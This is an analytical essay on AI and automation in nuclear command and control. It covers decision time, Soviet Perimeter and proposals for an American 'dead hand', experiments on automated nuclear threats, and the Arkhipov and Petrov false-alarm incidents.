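The time available to decide on a response varies widely. If the United States waits for both satellites and radars to confirm an attack, Barrett and colleagues' best guess is that it would have about 15 minutes for land-based missiles and effectively none for missiles from a nearby submarine. Acting on one kind of sensor alone would give it about 20 minutes for land-based missiles and just over three for submarine missiles. These figures draw on work from the 1980s but are still useful for working out when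 faster analysis would matter.

In their model, checking a first-stage false alarm takes an average of 3.5 minutes, with a plausible range of one to six. The chance that the alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y), where w is the decision time and y is the average checking time. With 3.25 minutes to decide, about 40 per cent of false alarms would still be unresolved. Software that halved the checking time would cut this to about 16 per cent. With 20 minutes to decide, fewer than 1 per cent would be unresolved even without the software.

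Faster analysis therefore helps most against nearby submarines. But the share of unresolved alarms depends only on the ratio of analysis time to decision time, so if faster weapons or a tighter schedule also halved the decision time, the share would return to 40 per cent.

Peter W. Singer, a writer on military technology, argues in AI Frontiers that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, are already cutting a leader's decision window from roughly 15–30 minutes to under ten. Satellites can still detect the rockets that launch these weapons, so much of the time would be lost because radar would confirm the attack later. The leader would then have less time to check the satellite warning against radar, as well as less time overall.

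States could also use up any time AI saves. STRATCOM has said it wants AI to accelerate decision-making, which would not necessarily give a president longer to decide. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, wants AI to create more time but warns that states may rush to automate and shorten their timelines instead. The Irregular Warfare Center argues that every structural trend in military AI now works against protecting the time between an alert and a response.

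Horowitz accepts part of this objection. He fears that faster conventional war could push states towards launch on warning, or towards giving lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. Faster analysis might also make launch on warning possible for a state that had been too slow to attempt it.

Launch policy could outweigh any gain from the software. Barrett and colleagues define launch on warning as acting on one kind of sensor and launch under attack as requiring two. Marsh, in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, found accidental war "not very probable" if the United States adopted launch under attack but significantly more likely under launch on warning. A state could use the minutes the software saves to wait for the second sensor or to fire sooner, and the software doesn't determine which it does.

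Other measures can more directly give leaders time to decide. Barrett and colleagues modelled what would happen if the United States and Russia kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so. Their median estimate of the annual chance of inadvertent nuclear war fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent. The estimates are very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent before the change, so the comparison is more informative than either figure.

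A few minutes might be enough to find a broken sensor, but leaders are unlikely to reconsider their whole approach in that time. Singer notes that leaders tend to fixate on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile Crisis came in its frantic early days. The Americans discarded them as the discussion continued. Software that analyzed a radar track two minutes faster would not give leaders that much more time to deliberate.

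### Whether leaders would defer to software

Singer mainly argues that leaders would neither hand a nuclear decision to a machine nor follow its advice against their own judgement. Politicians are usually confident in themselves, and he doubts that they would let an AI choose even a Supreme Court nominee. He also thinks voters would object, citing a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time".

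Singer thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to give up control. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to order a launch. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

Singer sees little military demand for such a system either. In the 2026 Iran war, armed forces used AI to find and track large numbers of moving targets, but nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have already chosen. CSIS's *Left of Launch* likewise places the uses of AI in the nuclear enterprise far from a launch decision, in areas such as intelligence, warning, modelling and maintenance. Horowitz adds that leaders do not like to limit their own options, and that the difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to the American military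 adopting it.

Leaving aside systems for automatic retaliation, these are good reasons to doubt that leaders would hand over the decision to start a nuclear war, but they are less persuasive about advice. One reader replied to Singer by asking whether a leader would really refuse to consult an AI that was the smartest political or military adviser ever, even as one adviser among many. Because the AI's advice would have helped form the leader's judgement, the leader might never follow it against that judgement.

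Leaders also see only information that other people's tools have already filtered. Lin imagines an automated chain that runs from the sensors to a high-confidence recommendation. The national leader could reject the recommendation but would have no other information to judge it by. A real chain would probably include people, but they too might see only the filtered assessment.

Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, warns in the Arms Control Association article on nuclear command that the leader may not even know software was involved. In a small example from outside nuclear command, Singer writes in his own article that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Presumably none of these leaders had decided to defer to AI.

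Defenders of AI advice reasonably argue that military analysis alone does not decide nuclear use. Vaddi calls nuclear use "inherently a political decision", in which a president also weighs personal experience, domestic politics and the likely reaction abroad. He sees strong reluctance to use nuclear weapons among American, Soviet and Chinese leaders. If analysis were enough, he says, the United States could have fed a war plan into a computer long ago. Leaders have also always depended on information filtered by other people, and tired or poorly trained officers make mistakes too.

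This reply is strongest in peacetime. A report of five incoming missiles on a quiet day would contradict almost everything else the president knew, and a reluctant leader would ask why anyone would attack that way. But in a crisis, the political situation might seem to confirm the false warning, especially if AI had also helped prepare the intelligence on the enemy's intentions.

Reluctance would still matter in a crisis, particularly for a leader who could absorb an attack and retaliate later. Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their weapons would survive a first strike. He thinks more vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate.

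## The case for more automation to guarantee retaliation

A state with a vulnerable arsenal may be tempted to automate because its leaders fear decapitation, an attack that kills them or cuts their communications before they can order retaliation. An enemy who expected such an attack to succeed might no longer be deterred. People who give priority to guaranteeing retaliation therefore see slow human decisions as a weakness in deterrence, and a few would let a machine order the retaliatory strike.

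Automated retaliation can appeal to people under pressure. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider ran a short, stressful crisis game in which some players feared that command and control would break down completely. RSN's *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in many sessions these players wanted to fully automate nuclear launch, though they rarely explained how.

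### An American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argue that the United States needs an automated system to guarantee retaliation because new weapons are shrinking the time a president has to respond. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile might leave only six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could slip past the sensors and hit the command system first, leaving the president no way to send an order.

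Under their proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out. It would rely on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, so it could act before any landed.

Lowther and McGiffin offer this as one option among four. The United States could instead build forces able to absorb a surprise attack, for example by using missiles that move by road and rail. It could strike first when intelligence showed an attack was coming, or place its own missiles close enough to its rivals to push them into arms control. They say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, whichever option the country picks. They also admit that AI could not learn nuclear war by repetition, as it learned Go.

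The proposal drew hostile responses. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted its "eerie similarities" to a Soviet system, and O’Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied within a month that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". A later ChinaTalk discussion concluded that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States does not.

Absorbing an attack before retaliating is a serious alternative to automation. Six minutes of warning is a crisis only for a country that must fire before the warheads land, and the United States does not have to. Lowther and McGiffin object that waiting means accepting many American deaths and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders. But an automatic launch would not stop missiles already in flight. It could ensure that surviving weapons still received an order, and the Soviet Union had worked on that problem decades earlier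 without relying on a launch before impact.

### How Perimeter worked

Perimeter, which many writers call the Dead Hand, was a backup for sending a launch order after an attack had wrecked the normal command system. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, explains how it fitted into Soviet procedure:

1. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
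2. If an alarm looked genuine, the duty officer at the General Staff's command centre set up a conference, probably of the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. This let a launch order pass through the system but did not order a launch.
3. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leaders could order a launch at that point or decide against one.
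4. The preliminary command also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.
5. If the reserve post gave the order, Perimeter's command rockets transmitted it straight to the missile silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

The Soviet Union tested the last step on 13 November 1984. *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes one missile taking off from Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia, and a large intercontinental missile leaving its silo in Kazakhstan about forty minutes later.

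People clearly had to switch the system on, but their role at the reserve post is much less certain. Imbrie and Buchanan say in *Hitting the Books* that once the system had run through its if-then checks, a low-ranking officer in a bunker decided whether to launch. Podvig thinks it is unknown how much autonomy the operators had.

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews for the Pentagon, contains two Soviet insiders' incompatible accounts of an automatic trigger for command rockets. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and blast pressure would trigger the rockets, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Viktor Surikov, whose team designed the trigger, said nine months later that it "was never realized". He said Marshal Sergei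 Akhromeev had rejected the design on Korobushin's advice.

A 1985 Soviet document fits Surikov's version better. In it, Oleg Belyakov, a Central Committee official, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention, which would be odd if the system already existed. The Soviet Union could still have built one later, but Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) concludes that it never did, and that Perimeter is only a communication system with no automatic response.

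Perimeter's present condition is also unclear. Viktor Yesin, who commanded the Strategic Rocket Forces in the 1990s, has described it as improved and functioning, but Imbrie and Buchanan note that he gave no technical details. Podvig told Thompson (2009) that the system was by then "just another cog in the machine".

### Why a guaranteed reply might favour waiting

Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet rocket forces, defended Perimeter as a safeguard against a mistaken launch. He told Thompson that if radar picked up an ambiguous signal, the leaders could turn the system on and wait. Nuclear explosions at home are far easier to confirm than distant launches, and if the radar had detected only geese, Perimeter would stand down. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of Thompson's Russian sources as saying the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads".

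The logic can be written as a simple inequality. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, and r the chance that retaliation will still happen if the leader waits. Let L be the cost of launching on a false alarm, and D the cost of suffering an attack and failing to retaliate. A leader who weighs only these costs will launch at once if

p(1 − r)D > (1 − p)L

Suppose the leader thinks L and D are equally bad. If waiting leaves only a one in ten chance of retaliating, launching makes sense once the warning is about 53 per cent likely to be real. If waiting leaves a nine in ten chance, the threshold rises to about 91 per cent. (A leader who thought killing millions by mistake was worse than failing to retaliate would have a higher threshold in both cases.)

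Soviet practice offers some support. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders could wait for proof of an attack before deciding, and did not feel they had to use their weapons or lose them. According to one document, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

But little of the credit belongs to Perimeter. In the late 1960s, before it had the system, the Soviet Union chose to ride out any attack before retaliating, partly because its radars could not give enough warning to do anything else. Not everyone in Moscow trusted the guarantee of retaliation, either. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders doubted that their missiles and communications could survive an attack and respond. Korobushin denied that anyone on his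 side would have struck first, but said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches.

These accounts differ on Soviet plans. Surikov's account still fits the inequality, since leaders who doubted they could retaliate later would have had more reason to fire early.

Yarynich's argument depends on the system waiting for explosions, but the system Lowther and McGiffin propose would act on sensor readings of incoming weapons. A president who switched it on would be automating launch on warning, and a false alarm from the sensors could start a war.

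### False activation and the chance to stop

Even a system that waits for explosions could fire by mistake. RAND, the policy research organisation, treats the Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was not on, and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. This is reassuring about peacetime, but in a crisis a conventional strike or a cyberattack might cut the links to Moscow, which would already meet one of the conditions for launch.

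Whether Perimeter reduces the total risk depends on how often leaders switch it on. Suppose that without it they would wrongly launch in one of every hundred grave false alarms, and that with it they would switch it on in every such alarm and wait. Perimeter would then reduce the risk only if it fired wrongly in fewer than one in a hundred activations. If having it also made leaders more willing to raise the alert, they could activate it in many lesser alarms, and it would have to be even more reliable. Podvig points out that the threshold for the preliminary command is "not prohibitively high", because the command is not an order to launch.

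Automation also removes the option of doing nothing. Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident. A president who writes the responses in advance can specify how many missiles should trigger each one, but cannot know why those missiles will be fired. A bunker officer could in principle hold back, but he would have no leader to consult and would know little about what had happened outside.

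### Whether automated threats are believed

A secret retaliation system can protect against decapitation, but it can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. For this reason, Belyakov's proposal included notifying the adversary. The nuclear theorist Herman Kahn compared such threats to a game of chicken, in which a driver can win by throwing his steering wheel out of the window so that he can't swerve. In a passage quoted by Imbrie and Buchanan, Kahn points out that the driver is in trouble if his opponent isn't watching.

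Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether removing human choice makes a nuclear threat more credible, in *Out of the Loop* (2025) and again in the peer-reviewed *Delegating Destruction* (2026). Their three experiments, all in Britain, described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, he keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect such an attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the AI system is switched on.

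The first two experiments used members of the public, who each saw one of these versions. The second experiment omitted a blunt statement that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, which made it a harder test. The third used Members of Parliament, who each saw both versions in random order. In all three, participants judged how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, whether Britain should help cross it, and how likely Russia was to use one by mistake.

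| Effect of automating the threat | 800 adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change (38.5 to 39.1 per cent) |
| Support for crossing Russia's line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Up more than 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3 to 28.2 per cent) |

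In the first experiment, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament.

Automated threats seemed more credible and more dangerous to the public. The MPs' answers are harder to explain, because automation made them more willing to back down without making them think a deliberate or accidental launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with the decision-maker, or that an unprecedented automated threat gave them a better excuse for retreating.

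The MPs also read a version in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. Support for crossing the line was 13.3 points lower under the automated threat than under this vague warning. About 9 of those points separated the automated threat from an explicit one that Putin controlled, so making the threat explicit accounted for the other 4 or so.

The design also meant that Russia did not have to prove the machine was on, which is the hardest part of making such a threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz concede that a state is unlikely to share its source code and has an incentive to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and think a claim might work even if it is only partly believed. They strongly oppose building such systems and recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces instead.

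The experiments offer little direct support for an American dead hand. They tested a threat meant to protect an invasion, whereas Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. A threat to retaliate for such an attack is already fairly believable, so automating it may add less credibility.

### Which arguments apply to advice

Automation makes a threat to retaliate more credible only if the launch is automatic, because software that advises a leader leaves the leader free to back down. Decision support would therefore do little for a state that wanted its threats to be more credible.

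Lowther and McGiffin think AI is perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and match it to a prepared option, though they expect this to ease the time pressure only "to a small degree".

The second-strike argument also applies to advice, because a leader who is more confident of being able to retaliate later must be surer of an attack before acting on a warning. In the earlier hypothetical false alarm, the display gave a 94 per cent probability of attack. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of retaliating later, and a launch threshold of 91 per cent, would launch if she believed that figure. Raising her chance of retaliating later to 99 per cent would raise the threshold to about 99 per cent, and she would wait. Survivable forces and communications can therefore protect against software that overstates the probability of attack, but only if the leader believes they will survive.

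Perimeter was close to decision support if a person at the reserve post had the final say. That officer would have received an automated finding that nuclear weapons had exploded and the country's leaders were gone, with few ways to check it and nobody senior to ask.

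## What Arkhipov and Petrov did, and whether it prevented nuclear use

The officer at Perimeter's reserve post would have had little to check and nobody to consult. Two Soviet officers who faced apparent attacks had more to go on. In 1962 Vasily Arkhipov could see the American planes that his captain reportedly took for attackers, and in 1983 Stanislav Petrov had colleagues watching the satellite pictures on which a computer had based its warning. Each decided that no attack was under way, and people who worry about AI in nuclear command often cite them as examples of the human doubt that software might remove. Popular accounts credit each man with preventing a nuclear war. That is probably wrong about Petrov and may be right about Arkhipov, though the evidence in Arkhipov's case is much weaker.

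### The hunt for B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left Kola Bay, in the Arctic, for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one with a nuclear warhead. Arkhipov, their brigade's chief of staff, sailed on B-59 under its captain, Valentin Savitsky. By late October the Cuban Missile Crisis had begun, and the US Navy was hunting the submarines without knowing about the nuclear torpedoes.

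The US Navy's procedure for making a submarine surface was to drop "four or five harmless explosive sound signals", after which the submarine should come up heading east (message of 24 October, in National Security Archive, 2012). The State Department sent the procedure to the Soviet foreign ministry, but the submarine commanders later said they never received it. On 27 October, American ships dropped repeated rounds of these practice depth charges (Burr and Blanton, 2002), and the men inside B-59 had no reason to think they were harmless.

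The crew were already in poor physical condition. In a 1997 talk, which appears in English as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov recalled temperatures of about 50°C in the submarines' compartments and up to 65°C near the diesel engines, with several times the normal level of carbon dioxide and too little drinking water. Many sailors fainted. Vadim Orlov, who led a nine-man radio interception group on B-59, compared the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. He thought the Americans had also used something stronger than practice charges. John Peterson, an officer on one of the American destroyers, acknowledged in 2002 that the signals might have sounded very different to the men below.

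The crew also did not know whether a war had started. They picked up what news they could from American public radio. Arkhipov said they understood that the situation was tense, but learned only after returning home that it had been close to war. A naval commander then told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

### Three accounts of Savitsky's order

In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov says the crisis occurred while the submarine was underwater. By his account, after about four hours of explosions, Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, lost his temper. He summoned the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo and ordered him to make it ready. "Maybe the war has already started up there," he shouted, and "We will die, but we will sink them all". Then he calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the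 political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

Arkhipov describes a later moment, when B-59 had surfaced at night with flat batteries among an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers. Planes passed 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, firing their cannon, and a searchlight blinded the men on the bridge. Savitsky "could not even understand what was happening". When he could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the boat.

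In his talk, Arkhipov did not mention any order to use a nuclear weapon or say that he helped stop one. He did say that the captain might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive after the first burst of cannon fire, and that once the boat was underwater, nobody would have asked whether the plane had been shooting at it or around it.

In a 2012 interview with the historian Svetlana Savranskaya, Ryurik Ketov, who had commanded another of the four submarines, gave a version that combines the two. According to the National Security Archive (2022), Ketov said that Savitsky thought the planes' fire was an attack, called for an urgent dive and ordered the nuclear torpedo prepared. He could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed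 him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

| Account | Where the witness was | When Savitsky reacted | What Savitsky ordered | What Arkhipov did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, but not on the conning tower | Underwater, before surfacing | The torpedo officer to ready the nuclear torpedo | Talked with Savitsky, who asked for his view |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | On the surface | Nothing, because he was too dazzled | Does not say |
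| Ketov | Commanding another submarine | On the surface | An urgent dive and preparation of the nuclear torpedo | Called Savitsky back and calmed him |

Orlov and Ketov disagree about whether the torpedo officer ever received the order. Savitsky may have lost his temper twice, but neither man describes two outbursts. The National Security Archive treats the accounts of Orlov and two other officers aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, as support for Ketov's. All four men served with Savitsky or knew him, but none saw what happened on the tower.

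Arkhipov did see it, and he had reasons to say little. He thought a 1995 newspaper article based on Orlov's memories was meant to defame Soviet naval leaders, and the National Security Archive regards his talk as the official public version. The commanders had kept the story quiet from the start. Their December 1962 draft report, which Arkhipov probably wrote, mentions no such incident on B-59.

American deck logs confirm the practice charges and B-59's surfacing that evening, but not what anyone said on board. Savitsky probably called for the nuclear torpedo, since several of his shipmates said so, but they were relying on memories more than thirty years old when they made their accounts public.

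### Whether three officers had to agree

Many retellings give Arkhipov a formal veto. The National Interest's *This One Soviet Submarine Nearly Started World War III* (2020) says that Maslennikov had agreed to the launch, and that his and Savitsky's approval would normally have been enough, but Arkhipov happened to be aboard and also had a say. Savranskaya has also said that two other officers would have had to confirm Savitsky's order.

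The testimony from B-59 does not describe such a rule. Orlov said only that Savitsky consulted the other two. Arkhipov quoted written instructions that allowed commanders to use conventional weapons on the navy chief's order or if their submarine came under armed attack, but he mentioned no vote. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov persuaded Savitsky and did not need a veto.

Other sources describe different rules. The National Security Archive says the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. According to a 2002 report in the Southeast Missourian, an American newspaper, Alexander Mozgovoi wrote in a Russian book that only a direct order from the defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo. If Mozgovoi was right, three officers on a submarine could not have authorised it even if they all agreed. Under the oral instructions, Savitsky could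 have used the torpedo only if an attack had holed his hull, and nobody reports that this happened.

Whatever the rule was, the weapons probably had no lock to enforce it. Podvig notes that Soviet nuclear weapons of the period had no blocking devices, and that naval crews took custody of the weapons once these were aboard.

Whether Arkhipov had a veto matters because designers can copy a veto more easily than a persuasive colleague. If he had none, the outcome on B-59 depended on Savitsky's willingness to listen to him. It probably helped that Arkhipov held the same rank as Savitsky and belonged to the brigade staff. His presence was also less of a coincidence than the retellings suggest, since Orlov says officers from brigade headquarters sailed on the submarines.

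### If Arkhipov had not been there

At a conference in Havana in October 2002, Thomas Blanton, the director of the National Security Archive, told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World printed the remark and added that a torpedo attack would almost certainly have led to annihilating American retaliation. For Blanton's claim to be true, Savitsky would have had to stay angry long enough for his crew to prepare and fire the weapon, the torpedo would have had to work, and President Kennedy would have had to answer one nuclear explosion at sea with a much larger attack.

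Savitsky might have calmed down without help. In Ketov's version, the blocked stairway kept him on the tower for a few moments, and he might have looked again and seen what Arkhipov saw. In Arkhipov's own account, the captain recovered his sight and understood the situation. In the worst case, with a clear stairway and no Arkhipov, Savitsky would have been underwater within a minute or so, convinced he was under attack and unable to see any evidence against it. He would have taken any further practice charges as confirmation.

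B-130 and B-36 offer a rough comparison, because American forces also made them surface and Arkhipov was on neither. The draft report of December 1962 records that American forces fired a torpedo at B-36 and missed because the boat was diving fast. Whether or not that happened, if B-36's captain believed it, he had better grounds than Savitsky for using his nuclear torpedo, and he did not use it. So captains could hold back without Arkhipov's help.

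The danger could still have been serious even though all three captains held back, because any one of them could have acted alone. If each had a 5 per cent chance of firing, the chance that at least one would fire was about 14 per cent. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and failing equipment might have led commanders to contemplate using nuclear weapons more than once.

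It is harder to guess what Kennedy would have done. He was already worried about the submarines and had discussed the signalling charges with his advisers. Arkhipov's talk quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that his brother asked whether they could avoid having their first exchange be with a Russian submarine. A president who wanted to avoid that fight might have tried hard to contain it. But he would just have lost ships and perhaps thousands of sailors to a nuclear weapon he did not know was there, on what historians generally consider the most dangerous day of the crisis.

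Arkhipov therefore probably reduced a real chance of a nuclear explosion at sea, though nobody can confidently estimate by how much. Whether he prevented a nuclear war depends on how Washington would have responded to such an explosion, which no witness on B-59 could have known.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

Petrov was a lieutenant colonel on duty at Serpukhov-15, a command centre south of Moscow for the Oko early-warning satellites. The Soviet Union had formally accepted the system only in December 1982. Soviet ground radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites were supposed to extend that to about 30.

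The false alarm came at a dangerous time. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a civilian airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet intelligence was running a programme called RYaN to look for signs of a surprise attack.

In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren and the word "launch" on a red, back-lit screen. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". About a minute later it reported a second launch, then a third, fourth and fifth, and the message changed to "missile strike".

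Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was about 32,000 kilometres up and viewing the missile fields around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana at a very shallow angle, through a long stretch of atmosphere. Soviet designers had chosen this angle so that the air would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from the ground and clouds, and the heat of a missile's exhaust would stand out.

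Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up. High clouds would then reflect sunlight towards the satellite in a concentrated beam instead of scattering it in all directions. The clouds were also above much of the air that would have absorbed the light. As one cloud after another reflected the sun, the computer would have counted more launches.

Forden and colleagues call this a guess, but it fits a Soviet commission's reported finding that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the same fields from a different angle, so the same glare could not affect both views.

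### What Petrov knew and what he reported

According to Podvig, the alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, apparently as far as the General Staff, when Petrov reported his own assessment that it was false. Popular accounts often say, wrongly, that he kept the warning from his superiors, and Keating's article on human oversight makes a similar claim. The BBC story says that he decided not to report the launches, but then quotes him calling army headquarters to report a malfunction.

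Petrov had one strong piece of evidence that the alarm was false. Observers at the command centre could look at the satellite's picture as well as the computer's analysis of it, and they saw no missiles. Under the rules, though, the computer's result took priority and the observers were only a support service. Petrov reported a malfunction even though the crew had checked the equipment and software and found no fault.

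Petrov also doubted the alert because it showed only five missiles, and he believed that an American attack would begin with a massive strike. He thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, even that autumn. The satellite system was new, and he and his colleagues knew that false alarms happened. The strength of the alert also bothered him, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks and he doubted that this one could have passed them all so cleanly.

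The ground radars showed no missiles either, but that gave Petrov little evidence of a false alarm. If satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and radars 15, the radars would have shown nothing during the first 15 minutes of a real attack. Petrov said he could not be sure that nothing had happened until 23 minutes after his call, so the call came early in the missiles' supposed flight. The "satellite radar operators" he mentioned to the BBC were probably the people watching the satellite's pictures.

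Even with this evidence, Petrov was unsure. "I thought the chances were 50-50," he told Shuster (2017) in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*. He added that he had not wanted to be responsible for starting a third world war.

### What a confirmed alarm would have led to

The BBC called a Soviet retaliatory strike "almost certain" in the political climate of 1983, and Shuster writes that Soviet leaders would have launched while the American missiles were still in the air. Podvig disagrees with both and thinks Soviet leaders would still have waited for nuclear explosions on their own territory, even though the Soviet Union had begun moving towards a faster response in the early 1980s.

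Petrov's centre was also near the bottom of the chain. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces were above it, and the General Staff was above them. Podvig finds no evidence that any of them was about to treat the alarm as real, and expects that someone would have recognised it as false in any case. If nobody had, the leadership could at most have issued the preliminary command, which was not an order to launch, and everyone would then have waited for explosions that would not have come.

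In an earlier incident, staff at the lowest level did not catch an error before it reached their superiors. On 13 January 1978, a commander at a radar site in the Soviet Far East was showing the equipment to a senior party official and ran the main computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land, and nobody began the launch procedure.

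Seven minutes is a narrow margin, and 1978 was a calmer year than 1983. People who think Petrov's choice mattered more can argue that a frightened leadership, already looking for signs of a surprise attack, might not have followed procedures written for normal times. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system could technically launch on warning, the capability General Korobushin had wanted. The evidence on Soviet procedure also comes mostly from memoirs and interviews. As recently as 2000, Forden and colleagues, including Podvig, wrote that it was unclear what arrangements for launch authority had been in place that night.

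Chatham House, the British policy institute, takes the middle position that the situation could have led to a preliminary command. That seems the most plausible danger, because the command would have removed one of the main safeguards during a very tense autumn, making a second mistake, such as a false report of an explosion, much more serious. But Soviet leaders needed to wait only about half an hour to learn that no missiles were coming.

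Petrov very probably ended the alarm sooner and spared his superiors some frightening minutes. He is unlikely to have prevented a nuclear launch, because the Soviet policy of waiting for explosions would have prevented one without him. But he could not have counted on that, and he did the right thing with what he knew.

An officer in the same position might matter more today. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision added large attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects that the procedures have not changed much and that the wording may be meant to leave enemies uncertain. If Russia did adopt launch on warning, it would lose the half-hour in which it could discover that an alarm was false. The United States has long had the option of firing before warheads land.

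### What a modern assessment tool would have shown them

In 1983 the computer issued its alert without taking account of the observers, who saw an empty satellite picture. Newer software could compare the infrared signal with the picture and warn the officer that they disagreed. It could also hide the disagreement by combining the two into one score, which would have deprived Petrov of his best evidence.

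The glare would probably not cause a false alarm in a Russian system now. Forden and colleagues write that engineers have changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections and have built up a large record of natural phenomena that can look like missiles. A model trained on the data available in 1983, before that record existed, would have had few examples of such glare and might have assigned the false warning as high a confidence level as the computer that Petrov overruled.

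His argument about the five missiles is more interesting, because the 1983 software could count launches but could not analyze why anyone would fire so few. A current language model could generate the argument that five missiles make no sense as a first strike, which would help an officer who had not thought of it. It could also generate the explanation that they were meant to kill the Soviet leadership before the main attack arrived. If its other information came from intelligence officers searching for signs of a surprise attack, it might well rank the second explanation higher.

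Petrov's suspicion of the 29 checks would be harder to build into software. Most scoring systems treat each passed check as another reason for confidence, even if all the checks used the same satellite signal, as they probably did here. Petrov had helped design and install the command centre, so he knew more than most officers about how it might fail. A tool could display its record of faults, but that record would be short for a system less than a year old.

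Petrov also sounded more confident than he was. He thought the chance of an attack was about 50 per cent, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false. An accurate tool would have reported 50 per cent, which would have been more honest but far more alarming. In the earlier example of a leader who expected to have little chance of retaliating later, launching made sense once the probability of attack reached about 53 per cent.

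Some of Petrov's restraint therefore came from his refusal to be the man who started a war, and had little to do with the quality of his evidence. Designers could build similar restraint into a tool by raising its alarm threshold, but armed forces that fear missing a real attack might not accept that. If Petrov had been wrong, Soviet leaders would have lost several minutes to respond.

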